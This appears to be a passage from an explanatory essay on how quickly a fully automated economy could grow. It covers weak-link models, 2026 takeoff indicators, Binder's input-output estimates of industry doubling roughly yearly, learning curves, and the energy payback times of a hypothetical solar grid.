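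The reply applies to Jones and Tonetti's estimate for cognitive work, but not to their simulations, which already let workers move. If everyone in cognitive jobs moved to other work and did it as well as the people already there, output would rise by nearly half instead of less than a fifth, with σ = 0.3 and other capital unchanged.

Many people couldn't switch that easily. Korinek and colleagues give the example of a software engineer who would have to become an electrician. In their extreme scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed by 2030. Slower automation would give people more time to retrain but would also spread the same gain in output over more years.

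Moving workers to the remaining tasks also raises output only once. When everyone is doing the last 5% of tasks, output can grow only as fast as the workforce grows and gets better at those tasks. Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve by 0.5% a year. For growth to stay high, machines would have to keep taking over some of the tasks people still do.

### Weak links outside the machine-building loop

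Jones and Tonetti's model has a single product, which people can consume, turn into machines or spend on research. The need for human kindergarten teachers therefore slows robot production in the model, although a real robot factory might not need kindergarten teachers.

Trammell and Korinek discuss a model in which machines can multiply without human help, but consumer goods and services still need people. If machines are poor substitutes for people in producing those goods and services, consumption grows only as fast as people become more productive.

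Physical output could therefore double every year while GDP grew much more slowly. Weak links in teaching, nursing or live sport would limit how much better off people became, but they wouldn't limit energy use, mining or the number of robots. A weak link inside the loop, such as repairing mining equipment or installing machine tools, would limit physical growth too. Physical output could grow this fast even if people kept most service jobs, as long as no task inside the loop still needed them.

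### What the data showed in 2026

In 2021 the economist William Nordhaus proposed six tests of whether an economic singularity was approaching and concluded that it wasn't near. Davidson took that result as a reason to doubt explosive growth within the next 20 years, but not as evidence about later growth. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Takeoff Tracker* now follows three of Nordhaus's tests for the United States, along with nine other indicators, and updates them monthly.

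The tracker compares the past year's average for each indicator with simulations of how it would probably have behaved if it had stayed around its 2010 level. A result at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence of a takeoff, and one between the 80th and 95th as mild evidence. In June 2026 the results were:

| Evidence of a takeoff | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of private business assets |
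| Mild | Computing equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, labour productivity, total factor productivity and energy use; real interest rates; two measures of how far capital alone produces goods |

The two strong results are weaker evidence than they look. Both shares were already rising before the recent advances in AI, and the tracker deliberately counts the continuation of an old trend as evidence. Two or three of the 12 indicators would reach at least the mild category by chance. Five did, but several of them measure overlapping things, such as the growing importance of software.

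The most direct measures of growth showed nothing unusual. Output growth was near its historical average, and both labour productivity and total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined) stayed close to recent levels. Total factor productivity in American private business grew by an average of 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023, according to Jones and Tonetti.

This is good evidence that no explosion had started, but it does little to show which kind of model is right. With weak links and machines improving at their general historical pace, output would look normal for decades even if it eventually exploded. A model with full automation would also show normal growth until machines could do the last essential tasks.

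The two measures of how far capital alone produces goods are more relevant to machines that copy themselves. Both give the share of spending on a product that goes to owners of capital instead of workers, counted across the whole supply chain. If machines could make more machines with no human labour, the share for those machines would be 100%. The share for electronics has been flat or slightly falling, and the highest share for any industry is below its peak earlier this century.

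## A fully automated US industry that doubles about once a year

If machines need no human workers, an economy can grow as fast as its machines can make more of themselves. Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), estimated that speed in the series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, using the US government's records of what every industry buys. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) summarizes the finding that once AI can do people's jobs, output could double about once a year with today's production methods and no other new technology. Binder measures physical output rather than GDP because such growth would upend the prices that GDP depends on.

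### Input-output tables

Input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s, record what industries need from one another. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, lists the electricity, ore and machining that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every five years, and the latest full tables describe about 400 industries in 2017. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry owns and how quickly they wear out.

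In the 1930s, the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to use such information to find an economy's self-reproduction rate, which is the fastest it can grow if all its output goes into making more of itself. For an invented economy with two industries, this rate can be calculated by hand.

### An economy of energy and machines

Suppose an economy makes only energy and machines, and all its machines are alike. In a power station, a machine produces 4 units of energy a year. In a factory, a machine makes 2 new machines a year, each of which takes 4 units of energy to build. A tenth of all machines wear out every year.

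Making one new machine a year takes half a machine in a factory, plus one machine in a power station to supply the 4 units of energy. The economy therefore needs 1.5 machines in service for every machine it makes in a year. Subtracting the machines that wear out gives the self-reproduction rate:

$$g = \frac{1}{1.5} - 0.1 \approx 0.567 \text{ a year}$$

An economy with 300 machines should put 100 in factories and 200 in power stations. It then makes 200 new machines a year and loses 30, a net gain of 170, or 0.567 per existing machine. If new machines start work immediately, growth compounds continuously and the doubling time is ln 2 / 0.567, or 1.22 years. Binder's growth rates are also continuous, so a rate of 0.69 means one doubling a year.

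If 280 of the machines were in power stations and only 20 in factories, the power stations would produce 1,120 units of energy. The factories could use only 160, and households would use the other 960. The factories would make 40 machines, 30 of which would replace worn-out ones, so the economy would grow by 3.3% a year. That is about as fast as the world economy grows now, even though the same technology could double this economy in 15 months.

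The real economy is closer to the slow version because, according to Binder, we consume about four-fifths of what we produce, and most investment replaces worn-out equipment. Robots would change this by staffing many more factories.

For a real economy the calculation has the same form, with one row for every industry:

$$x = Ax + Dx + gBx$$

Here *x* lists what each industry makes in a year. *Ax* is what industries use up in production, such as the energy that goes into machines. *Dx* is what they need to replace worn-out equipment, and *gBx* is the new equipment and buildings they need to grow at the rate *g*. Only one value of *g* lets every industry grow at the same rate with positive output, and it is the fastest rate the economy can sustain. The solution also gives the mix of industries that achieves this rate.

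### Replacing workers with robots and computers

To apply this to the United States, Binder adds two industries to the 2017 tables, one that makes robots and one that runs data centres. Every other industry then buys from these two instead of using human labour.

A robot body costs $30,000 in the central case. Humanoid robots have parts similar to those in cars, and Binder expects them to cost about as much as cars once factories mass-produce them. Tesla reportedly hopes to sell its Optimus robot for $20,000. A robot that works nearly around the clock replaces about four full-time workers, so the body costs about $7,500 per worker replaced.

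Like Erdil and Besiroglu, Binder assumes that 10¹⁵ operations per second are enough to match a human brain. A server with eight AI chips can do about 30 times that. It can also run all 8,760 hours of the year, while people work only about 2,000, so one server can replace about 130 workers. Including its share of the building, cooling and power supply, the server costs $425,000, or about $3,300 per worker.

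Replacing a manual worker therefore takes about $11,000 of equipment, while Binder assumes an employer pays $70,000 a year for that worker. The table shows the resulting growth rates, with doubling times in brackets.

| How intensively plants run | Free labour | Central costs | Tenfold robot and computing costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.33 (2.1 years) |
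| At full capacity within present shifts | 0.77 (0.90 years) | 0.72 (0.97 years) | 0.42 (1.7 years) |
| Around the clock, with normal stoppages | 0.85 (0.81 years) | 0.79 (0.88 years) | 0.46 (1.5 years) |
| Every hour of the week, with no stoppages | 1.38 (0.50 years) | 1.26 (0.55 years) | 0.69 (1.0 year) |

Longer hours speed up growth because each machine makes more in a year. The last row is a theoretical maximum, since machines need maintenance and cutting tools wear out. Binder expects robot factories to fall between the last two rows. The corrections below usually start from a growth rate of 0.788 a year, the unrounded central figure for plants that run around the clock. At that rate, industry doubles in ten and a half months.

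According to Binder's August article, even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect growth. This seems inconsistent with the table, where such a rise cuts the growth rate by about 40%, though growth would still be fast by historical standards. The plausible range for the computing estimate also covers four orders of magnitude, so AI workers could need a hundred times as much computing as in the central case. The table doesn't include the upper end of that range.

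### How far to trust the tables

In the fastest-growing economy, machinery would make up 17% of output, compared with 1.1% in America's economy. Construction would rise from under 5% to almost 20%, and primary metals from 0.6% to nearly 7%. Robots would make up 1.4% and data centres 0.5%. These shares are calculated at present prices, which would change.

Input-output analysis has worked well for smaller changes. In 1945 Leontief used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he came within a couple of percentage points. That success only modestly supports a projection in which the machinery industry's share of output grows sixteenfold. Input-output tables describe average plants at their present scale, and Binder assumes that doubling both the number of plants and total inputs would double output.

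The model also leaves out foreign trade, so American industry has to make everything it needs, including goods the country now imports, using the methods of its existing plants. Binder therefore repeated the calculation for other rich countries with less detailed data. With free labour and present working hours, the growth rates run from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France, excluding Britain and Ireland, whose figures Binder considers unreliable. On the same data, the United States gets 0.54, which is also the average. The American result is therefore typical of the countries compared, although the comparison doesn't include China.

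### Delays, poorer ores and the end of cheap oil

The calculation so far assumes that factories open as soon as someone pays for them and that mines and oil wells never get worse. The table shows how much correcting each assumption on its own changes the central case.

| Correction | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.88 years |
| Poorer metal ores | 0.77 | 0.90 years |
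| Delays of six months for structures and five weeks for equipment | 0.66 | 1.1 years |
| Oil and gas extraction needs five times as much capital | 0.58 | 1.2 years |
| Nuclear grid, at projected 2030 costs | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
| Solar grid with four hours of batteries, at projected 2030 costs | 0.45 | 1.5 years |

Construction delays are more expensive in a fast-growing economy. At an interest rate of 5%, waiting two years for a factory adds about 10% to the cost of its capital. If the economy grows at a continuous rate of 0.8 a year, the same capital could have grown fivefold elsewhere in those two years.

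The delays in the table are averages over all the materials in a project. Builders install the last parts of a factory just before it opens, so the average part waits about half the construction time. A six-month delay therefore means a year of building. Most factories take one to two years, but Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could finish structures in three to six months. If they can't, and the average delay for structures is two years, growth falls to about 0.48.

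Delays slow growth but don't stop it, because machines from earlier investment keep arriving. In the two-sector economy, a six-month delay lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 1.6 years, and even a two-year delay lengthens it to 2.5 years.

Poorer ores matter little over the first several doublings. Mines would need two to three times as much equipment per tonne of copper or nickel, and about 1.5 times as much for iron. But mining is only about 1% of output, so growth falls by 0.02 a year. Total mineral stocks become important only in a much larger economy.

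Oil is a more serious problem. The world has extracted about 1,570 billion barrels and could recover about 1,500 billion more. Binder estimates that building an economy five times as large by present methods would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion barrels. Cheap oil would therefore run out after about two doublings. Gas and coal would last longer, but burning them on that scale would do enormous damage to the climate.

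The alternative is to electrify industry and replace the grid. Solar panels and batteries need more capital than fossil fuel plants to supply the same electricity, so more of the economy's output has to go into energy. At 2023 costs, an economy running on solar and batteries would grow at a rate of only 0.37 per year, doubling every 1.9 years. Binder's calculation includes four hours of storage, which wouldn't last through a night, so a grid that relied on solar power alone would need more batteries.

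Binder's combined estimate makes milder assumptions about energy. It doubles the capital needed for mining and fossil fuels, adds delays of six months for structures and one month for equipment, and gets a growth rate of 0.59 a year, or a doubling time of 1.2 years. The doubled capital is meant to cover both poorer ores and a renewable grid, but on its own it lowers growth only to 0.70, while the explicit calculations for nuclear and solar grids give 0.50 and 0.45. If delays have a similar effect on the solar economy, it grows at about 0.4 a year and doubles in about 1.7 years, so "about a year" understates the doubling time of an economy that stops burning fossil fuels.

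The doubling time could also be shorter, because these calculations assume production methods designed around human workers and low interest rates. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates a doubling time of four to eight months with faster methods that already exist or once did.

### How much people consume

The calculation so far assumes that the economy reinvests everything. If people consumed half of the output that remains after replacing worn-out equipment, the growth rate would halve. Binder estimates that the economy and consumption would then both double about every 20 months.

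Economists have a standard formula for how much a society would choose to reinvest:

$$g = \frac{r-\rho}{\eta}$$

Here *r* is the self-reproduction rate, ρ is how heavily people discount the future, and η is how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Estimates of η range from about 1 to 2. With *r* = 0.59, ρ = 0.1 and η = 1.5, the growth rate is 0.33. Binder's illustration gives 0.32, or a doubling time of 2.2 years.

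Competition could push reinvestment higher. Suppose two countries start at the same size with a self-reproduction rate of 0.8. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first will produce more than twice as much after two years. But people who expect war or another catastrophe have less reason to save, which raises ρ and slows growth.

Consumption and a clean grid together could bring growth below the usual threshold for "explosive". The solar economy with delays grows at about 0.4 a year if it reinvests everything. If it reinvests half, the rate falls to 0.2, which means it grows 22% a year and doubles every three and a half years. That is still about seven times as fast as the world economy grows today.

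### Why the first doubling is the slowest

All these rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy has too many shops, offices and houses for maximum growth, and too few machine factories and steelworks.

In the two-sector economy, growth is slow at first and speeds up as the mix of machines changes. The economy starts with 280 machines in power stations and 20 in factories, and households keep using 960 units of energy. All growth comes from the 20 factory machines and the 40 power-station machines that supply them. Those 60 machines also have to replace whatever wears out among the other 240, so the economy gains only 10 machines a year at first. Energy output takes 5.7 years to double. The next doubling takes 1.9 years and the one after that 1.5, as the doubling time approaches 1.2 years.

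Binder models the real transition with a simplified, 71-industry version of the 2017 tables. A planner decides what each industry should build, and consumption can't fall below its present level. Machinery and metal production double within months because they start so small. Electricity grows the slowest of the important industries because it is already large and power stations need a lot of capital. If plants run as they do now, electricity and other utilities take 4.3 years to double the first time, 1.9 years the second time and 1.5 years the third.

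If plants run around the clock, the first doubling takes 2.4 years. If new equipment and buildings also take half a year to come into use and the economy reinvests half of its output, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3. Binder summarizes this as four years for the first doubling of electricity and two for the next. If the economy reinvests 30% and the delays last a year, the first doubling still takes less than seven years.

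Converting existing buildings and machines wouldn't speed up growth much. Most are in use making things people need, and a house contains little that a steelworks could use. Even if builders could recover an unrealistically large share of the materials, the first doubling would come only a few months sooner.

A slow start to investment would have a limited effect, because the automated industry would soon supply nearly all of its own capital. In a simpler calculation, Binder assumes that investors put a fixed share of GDP each year into a fully automated industry that reinvests all its own output. If they invest 13% of GDP, roughly what the United States now spends on structures, equipment and housing, total output doubles in about five years. If they invest only 0.1%, it doubles in about twelve.

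### Why goods may get dearer first

Physical goods would probably become more expensive during the first years of the transition, because investors would compete for machine tools, building materials and construction workers to build robot factories that had not yet produced anything. Higher prices would lead idle plants to reopen. Binder thinks more people might work in factories during the boom.

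The memory-chip shortage of 2026 is a small example. Demand from AI data centres has exceeded supply, raising the prices of phones and computers.

A general boom would cause similar shortages in many industries at once, and prices would rise until new factories opened and their output pushed prices back down. The memory shortage illustrates only the shortage and the rise in prices, because people still build and run the chip plants.

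### Two rougher routes to the same answer

Davidson and a colleague, Hadshar, made simpler estimates a year before Binder's series, in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). One starts with American manufacturers, which in 2022 produced about $2.6 of value for every $5.4 of physical capital. If all that value were new physical capital, the stock would double in about two years.

Davidson and Hadshar shorten this to a year or less because they expect capable AI to manage factories two to four times as productively. They treat running plants day and night as roughly offsetting the cost of robots and the time it takes to build factories. But manufacturing depends on power stations, mines and roads, which also have to double, and Binder includes them.

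The other approach starts with how long a robot takes to pay for itself. A manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar assume that a robot works three times as many hours and is twice as productive per hour, so its work is worth $240,000 a year. A robot that costs $100,000 would then pay for itself in five months. Binder makes the same comparison with a $30,000 robot and a wage of $30 an hour, and gets six weeks.

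Neither payback time is a doubling time for the economy, because a robot's price includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it, while a growing economy has to build whole new factories. Forethought calculates that the factory's share of the cost rises tenfold if it is normally spread over ten years but the economy doubles in one. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen their estimate of the doubling time to between one and two years. They then shorten it to about a year, assuming that human thinking now accounts for half the cost of a robot and that AI would do it almost for free.

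The three estimates agree less than their common answer suggests. Davidson and Hadshar get a doubling time of about two years from the value of factories and one to two years from the cost of robots. Those figures come before they allow for cheap AI thinking, which they do with rough guesses. Binder gets close to one year without assuming better management, mainly by counting equipment across the whole supply chain and assuming it runs for longer. Together, the estimates make a doubling time of one to three years much more plausible than one of a month or a decade.

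Davidson and Hadshar also expect large gains before robots take over physical work. AI could coach manual workers through phones and cameras, organise firms better and move office workers into physical jobs. They estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold: twofold from better work, threefold from better firms and twofold from extra workers. That would be more than three doublings with hardly any robots. But the threefold gain from better firms looks too high. Binder cites official figures showing that a plant near the top of its industry makes only about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs, and thinks better management and technology could close about a third of that gap.

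### Could chip factories hold everything back?

Every AI worker needs computer chips, and advanced chips are among the hardest things to make. A wafer spends about 90 days in production, new plants take years to build, and the machines that print the finest circuits are scarce. If chip production could double only every three or four years, the robot workforce might not be able to grow any faster.

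Binder answers that chips would be a small part of the economy. Data centres make up only 0.5% of output in the fast-growing mix, and about half of their capital is semiconductors. In a small industry, starting more plants earlier can make up for long delays. If the economy grows at 0.59 a year and has to pay for chip plants two years in advance, it must commit about three times as much capital to them as it would without the delay. It could afford to do this.

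But an industry that accounts for a small share of costs can't necessarily expand quickly, and a shortage of chips could hold back the rest of the economy. The input-output tables record what chips cost and rest on the assumption that doubling the inputs to chipmaking doubles the supply of chips. A shortage of engineers or of a specialised machine would affect only the prices in the tables.

Existing production gives a better idea of how soon chips would run short. The research group Epoch AI estimates in its *Data Insights* series that Broadcom shipped AI chips equal to 2 million of Nvidia's H100 processors in the third quarter of 2026. Binder's server has eight H100s and replaces 130 workers. At that rate, one company's shipments in three months could replace about 32 million workers. If an AI worker needs a hundred times as much computing, the same chips could replace only about 325,000.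 Whether chips are a bottleneck therefore depends mostly on how much computing each AI worker needs.

Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a surge in demand, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At the more recent rate it doubles every nine months, faster than the roughly yearly doubling of the whole automated economy.

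This growth is partly due to better chips. The total computing power of the chips Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, but the number of chips rose by only about 65%. AI companies have also taken capacity away from other products, as the memory shortage shows. In Binder's model, technology stays the same and other industries also need chips, so the number of chip plants has to double. The sales figures don't show that this can happen in a year. I expect chips to slow the first doublings if AI workers need a lot of computing, but an economy that could build every other kind of factory quickly would have the means and the incentive to solve the problem.

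### Whether AI can run the robots

Moorhouse interviewed Binder for the podcast episode *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse 2026). The person who reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum comments that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but show very little about how likely it is. That is a fair description of the growth rates, because they all assume AI that can already do the work.

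Binder does argue for that starting point separately. AI that could do every remote job would have to be good at real-time control, spatial reasoning and predicting how objects move, because jobs such as animation and mechanical engineering require these abilities. The same abilities would let it control a robot. Suitable machines have existed for decades. Operators have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons have operated by remote control. Robots can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers.

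Remote manipulators show that a machine can do skilled work under a competent controller. They provide little evidence about whether a machine could match a worker's speed, because employers have used them only where people couldn't be present. Forethought expects AI to take over physical work later than office work. Physical tasks are more varied, and recordings of how people do them are scarce and expensive to collect. In August 2026, Binder wrote that AI was still not close to doing all the cognitive work people do.

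Growth could still be rapid if robots were slow or clumsy. A robot that works at a tenth of the expected speed is equivalent to one that costs ten times as much. In the table with tenfold robot and computing costs, the economy still doubles in a year and a half if plants run around the clock.

Tasks that robots can't do at all are a bigger problem. Binder relies on freed workers moving to these tasks. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold, or a little over four doublings, before industry ran out of workers. Retraining could slow this growth. But industry here includes only mining, energy, construction and manufacturing, and most people now work outside those sectors, so it could draw on many more people than its present workforce.

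### Who would buy the output

In a fast-growing automated economy, most of the customers would be other businesses. Steelworks would sell to machine makers, machine makers to builders, and builders to steelworks. People sometimes object that production can't double every year because nobody wants twice as many cars every year, but cars and kitchens would be a small part of output.

Growth still requires demand, since owners build factories for what they expect to get from them. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Output could therefore double between three and four times before everyone consumed as much as many people already do. But if wages fell and a few owners received most of the income, poor people could not buy the houses or refrigerators they need unless governments or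 the owners gave them money.

After those doublings, the case for continued growth depends more on rivalry and new wants. Countries might keep expanding for fear of falling behind, and companies for fear of losing their markets. People might also want things that are now too expensive for almost anyone, such as custom-built mansions or round-the-clock personal care. But if most owners decided they had enough and no rival forced them to continue, they could consume more of the output and let growth slow, even though their machines could still double every year.

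## What it would take to double in months or weeks

*The AI Industrial Explosion* arrives at a one-year doubling time by assuming today's production methods, but full automation would make other methods more profitable. Robots and computing would cost about 8% of the wages they replaced, and money tied up in a factory for a year could have doubled elsewhere. Later parts of the series estimate how much faster industry could grow with methods suited to those prices.

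### Known methods, rearranged for robots

Binder starts with plants that run around the clock and gives each industry its own delays. It assumes that there is no wait for permits and that construction is as fast as anyone has achieved. Growth is then 0.68 a year, a doubling every twelve months.

Removing everything that exists only for human workers raises the rate to 0.88. Most of the saving comes from eliminating offices, but factories would also need no car parks or changing rooms, and trucks would need no cabs. Binder is most sure of this gain. Bringing the average plant closer to the best ones adds less, partly because the best plants save labour, which robots would already have made cheap.

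Equipment that wears out sooner would help more. If the economy doubles every year, it grows about a billionfold during the life of a 30-year machine, so the machine is a negligible part of industry for nearly all of that time. A cheaper machine that lasts a few years is a better investment. On its own, this change raises growth from 0.68 to slightly under 0.85, and about half of the gain comes from flimsier buildings. But the limits on how far each kind of equipment can shrink are estimates by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and are not based on measurements.

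Cheap labour would also lead companies to use more robots and less machinery. In Binder's model, half of all industries cut the machinery they use per unit of output by more than half. The model extrapolates from studies of small wage changes to a wage fall of more than 90%, so the size of this gain is very uncertain.

Using older production methods would also reduce the machinery needed. American industry has spent seven decades replacing workers with machines, which raises output per worker but requires more capital per unit of output. As a result, the self-reproduction rate with free labour has more than halved since 1947. If robots made labour cheap, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers could be a better investment than a 2017 mill with five workers and far more machinery.

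Binder found 97 industries out of 398 whose products are similar enough to compare across the decades. For each, a computer program picks the cheapest method from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017. It has to take the whole method, so if it picks the 1972 method for smelting aluminium, it must also take the buildings and law firms that went with that method in 1972.

| Production methods | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
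|---|---|---|
| Today's, with construction delays | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Today's, without offices and other facilities for workers | 0.88 | 9.5 months |
| The same, plus older methods for goods comparable by weight or energy | 1.12 | 7.4 months |
| Today's, with no workers' facilities, better plants, shorter-lived equipment and more robots | 1.28 to 1.41 | 5.9 to 6.5 months |
| Older methods for all 97 industries, with no workers' facilities, better plants and shorter-lived equipment | 1.69 to 1.84 | 4.5 to 4.9 months |

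Binder's central range is a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, which means doubling every four to eight months. The slow end is better supported, because doubling in seven and a half months requires only empty offices and old methods of producing goods such as steel and electricity. Doubling in five months depends on several uncertain gains combined. If people consumed half of the surplus, the doubling time would rise to between eight and seventeen months.

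### Why delays come to dominate

More productive machines help less and less if construction takes as long as before. Suppose existing machines make new ones at a rate *r*, as a fraction of the stock per year, and each new machine starts work *L* years after the economy has paid for it. An economy growing at the rate *g* was smaller by a factor of *e^{gL}* when it paid for the machines that start work today. Therefore

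$$g = r\,e^{-gL}$$

If the delay *L* is much shorter than the doubling time, *g* is close to *r*. If it is much longer, *g* is roughly ln(*rL*)/*L*, so raising *r* has little effect and shortening *L* has a large one. The table gives solutions to the equation for several cases.

| Doubling time with no delay | One-month delay | Three-month delay | Six-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 12.7 months | 13.9 months | 15.7 months |
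| 6 months | 6.7 months | 7.8 months | 9.4 months |
| 3 months | 3.6 months | 4.7 months | 6.0 months |
| 1 month | 1.6 months | 2.4 months | 3.4 months |

With a six-month delay, making machines twelve times as productive shortens the doubling time less than fivefold.

An economy that doubles every month grows eightfold in three months. If new machines took three months to start work, the working machines would have to produce eight times as much as they would with no delay. They would need to reproduce their own value in five and a half days instead of 44.

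To double in a month or less, an economy would have to build its factories in weeks. Better management can shorten construction, but some of the delay is physical. Concrete has to harden, and the lining of a new furnace cracks if it heats up too quickly.

### Learning by building robots

Growth could also speed up because robots get cheaper as companies make more of them. If each robot takes half as many resources to make, the same factories can produce twice as many, and the number of robots grows twice as fast. Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought looked for evidence on how much production must rise before this happens. They found no trustworthy figures for robots, so they used figures from other industries.

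| Sector | Doublings of production needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 |
| Energy | 2 to 10 |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 |
| Agriculture | 2 to 10 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Robots, according to the investment firm ARK Invest, without raw data | 1 |

The figures for agriculture, the whole economy and chips come from Bloom and colleagues and count doublings of research spending, not of production. Using them for robots assumes that research doubles whenever the number of robots does. From the whole table, Davidson and Hadshar infer that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

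Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, which is hyperbolic growth with *b* = 1/3. Each doubling then takes 79% as long as the one before. The doublings take 12 months, 9.5, 7.6, 6.0 and so on, and the twelfth is the first to take less than a month.

| Doublings needed to double the growth rate | Years until a doubling takes less than a month | Growth in output by then |
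|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 16-fold |
| 3 | 4.5 | about 2,000-fold |
| 5 | 7.1 | about 260,000-fold |
| 10 | 13.7 | about 70 billion-fold |

Davidson and Hadshar think robot production has plenty of room to grow, because companies have made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots so far. If robots used as much power as a human body, 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could run 100 trillion of them, a billion times as many as 100,000. Extending the learning curves that far gives doubling times of a few days on cautious assumptions and a few hours on moderate ones.

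But power stations, mines and steelworks already exist on a huge scale, so they can double far fewer times, which leaves less room for experience to lower their costs. That same 5% of sunlight is only about 550 times the power the world uses now, or nine doublings. If the cost of everything halved after every three doublings, nine would cut the doubling time from a year to about six weeks. If each halving took five doublings, the doubling time would still be about three and a half months. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that the cost of some other kind of equipment might fall more slowly with experience than the cost of robots, and that this could slow the growth in robots.

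The sequence also leaves out construction delays, which would have to shrink along with costs. Past data can't easily show whether costs fell because companies produced more or because researchers had more time, since both usually increased together. If learning depends on slow experiments, companies would learn less from ten doublings squeezed into four years.

Robot production is still far from these speeds. The latest doubling in the world's stock of robots took about six years. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled about every two years while demand was high. The number of humanoid robots has recently grown faster, but Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* points out that going from a few hundred to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, because few humanoids can do useful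 work yet.

### Energy payback time

Energy payback time is how long an energy source must run to produce the energy used to build it. A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and produces 10 MJ a day pays back in ten days. Even if all the panels' output went into making more panels, their number could grow by only a tenth a day, doubling every 6.9 days. In general, the growth rate can't exceed one divided by the payback time. This limit applies to the whole economy unless the energy needed per unit of output falls.

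Today's silicon panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them. Binder calculates that an economy with no construction delays and no facilities for workers could double in about seven months if it burned fossil fuels, but would need about 17 months if it ran on today's solar power. The range of four to eight months therefore assumes an economy that still burns fossil fuels.

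Most of the material in a solar panel is there to survive 25 years of weather. Binder's alternative is a plastic film that needs to last only one year. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre, and robots would roll it out over the ground and fasten it with steel staples. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a crystalline material that absorbs light so strongly that each layer can be half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. One layer captures visible light and the other infrared. At a sunny site, the film delivers an average of 40 watts per square metre over day and night. Making it takes about 4 MJ per square metre, so the film alone generates the energy used to make it in little more than a day.

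Moving the electricity takes more energy than making the film. Copper cables collect the current from each hectare, converters raise the voltage, and bare aluminium lines on steel towers carry the power to industry. Iron-air batteries supply the grid at night. They store energy by turning iron ore into metallic iron, and release it by letting the iron rust. They return about 55% of the energy put into them, compared with 85% to 90% for lithium-ion batteries, but need roughly a tenth of the material.

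With batteries and a 1,000-kilometre line, the system takes about 10 days to generate as much energy as was used to build it. The cables, converters and lines account for nearly two-thirds of the energy used. Without batteries, it would take 12 days, because the lines would have to be thick enough for the midday peak and would carry nothing at night.

More efficient smelting or chemistry could shorten these times by a factor of three or four at most. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum energy that thermodynamics allows. Nearly all the improvement over today's panels comes from using less material.

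### Counting the factories

The ten-day figure leaves out the energy needed to build the smelters and factories that make the grid. Building an aluminium smelting cell takes about 2.6 terajoules. The metal it produces in a year takes about 62 terajoules to make, so production uses as much energy in about 16 days as building the cell did. If the cell runs for many years, building it accounts for only a small share of the total energy used.

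In a fast-growing economy, though, most equipment is new. At a growth rate *g*, its average age is 1/*g*, so the energy that built it has less output to spread over. Adding up 36 processes, Binder gets a total payback time of *P* + *Qg*, where *P* is 10.4 days for the grid itself and *Q* is 154 square days for the factories. At the fastest possible growth,

$$\frac{1}{g} = P + Qg$$

The solution is a growth rate of 5.4% a day. Including the factories, the payback time is about 19 days, and the energy supply can double every 13 days. The table adds the time needed to process materials and build the factories.

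| Design | Payback time of the grid alone | Shortest doubling time with factories | Shortest doubling time with factories and delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power used on site, no batteries | 1.7 days | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
| Power used on site, batteries | 4.3 days | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 km line, no batteries | 12.3 days | 19 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 km line, batteries | 10.4 days | 13 days | 16 days |

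These delays apply if every factory stands next to its suppliers. If materials spend up to twelve days in transit or storage between steps, the shortest doubling time for all four designs stays between about ten days and a month. If the factories need as much capital as today's, the 1,000-kilometre system with batteries takes 32 days to double even without delays.

Nobody has built such a grid. Two-layer perovskite cells have reached 28% efficiency in laboratories, but manufacturers don't yet make them on a large scale. One of the battery's catalysts has lasted hundreds of hours in tests, but the design needs it to last a year. Claude helped design the system and estimated the factories' size and construction time. Still, even if the payback time were several times longer than Binder calculates, it would be far below today's one year.

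Ten days to a month is a limit for energy alone, and the rest of the economy may take much longer to double. Even if energy were free, today's other industries could double only about every five and a half months, because machine tools and steel would become the bottleneck. Binder expects mining and smelting to keep up with a faster energy supply, but is less sure about robots, vehicles and chips, which have long supply chains and are hard to analyse from physical principles. Even the plant that makes the grid's silicon power switches, which are simpler than AI chips, must run for 151 days before the energy passing through it matches the energy that built it. The energy supply could grow fast enough for Hanson's doubling time of a month, but every other essential industry would have to double that fast too.

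### What living things show

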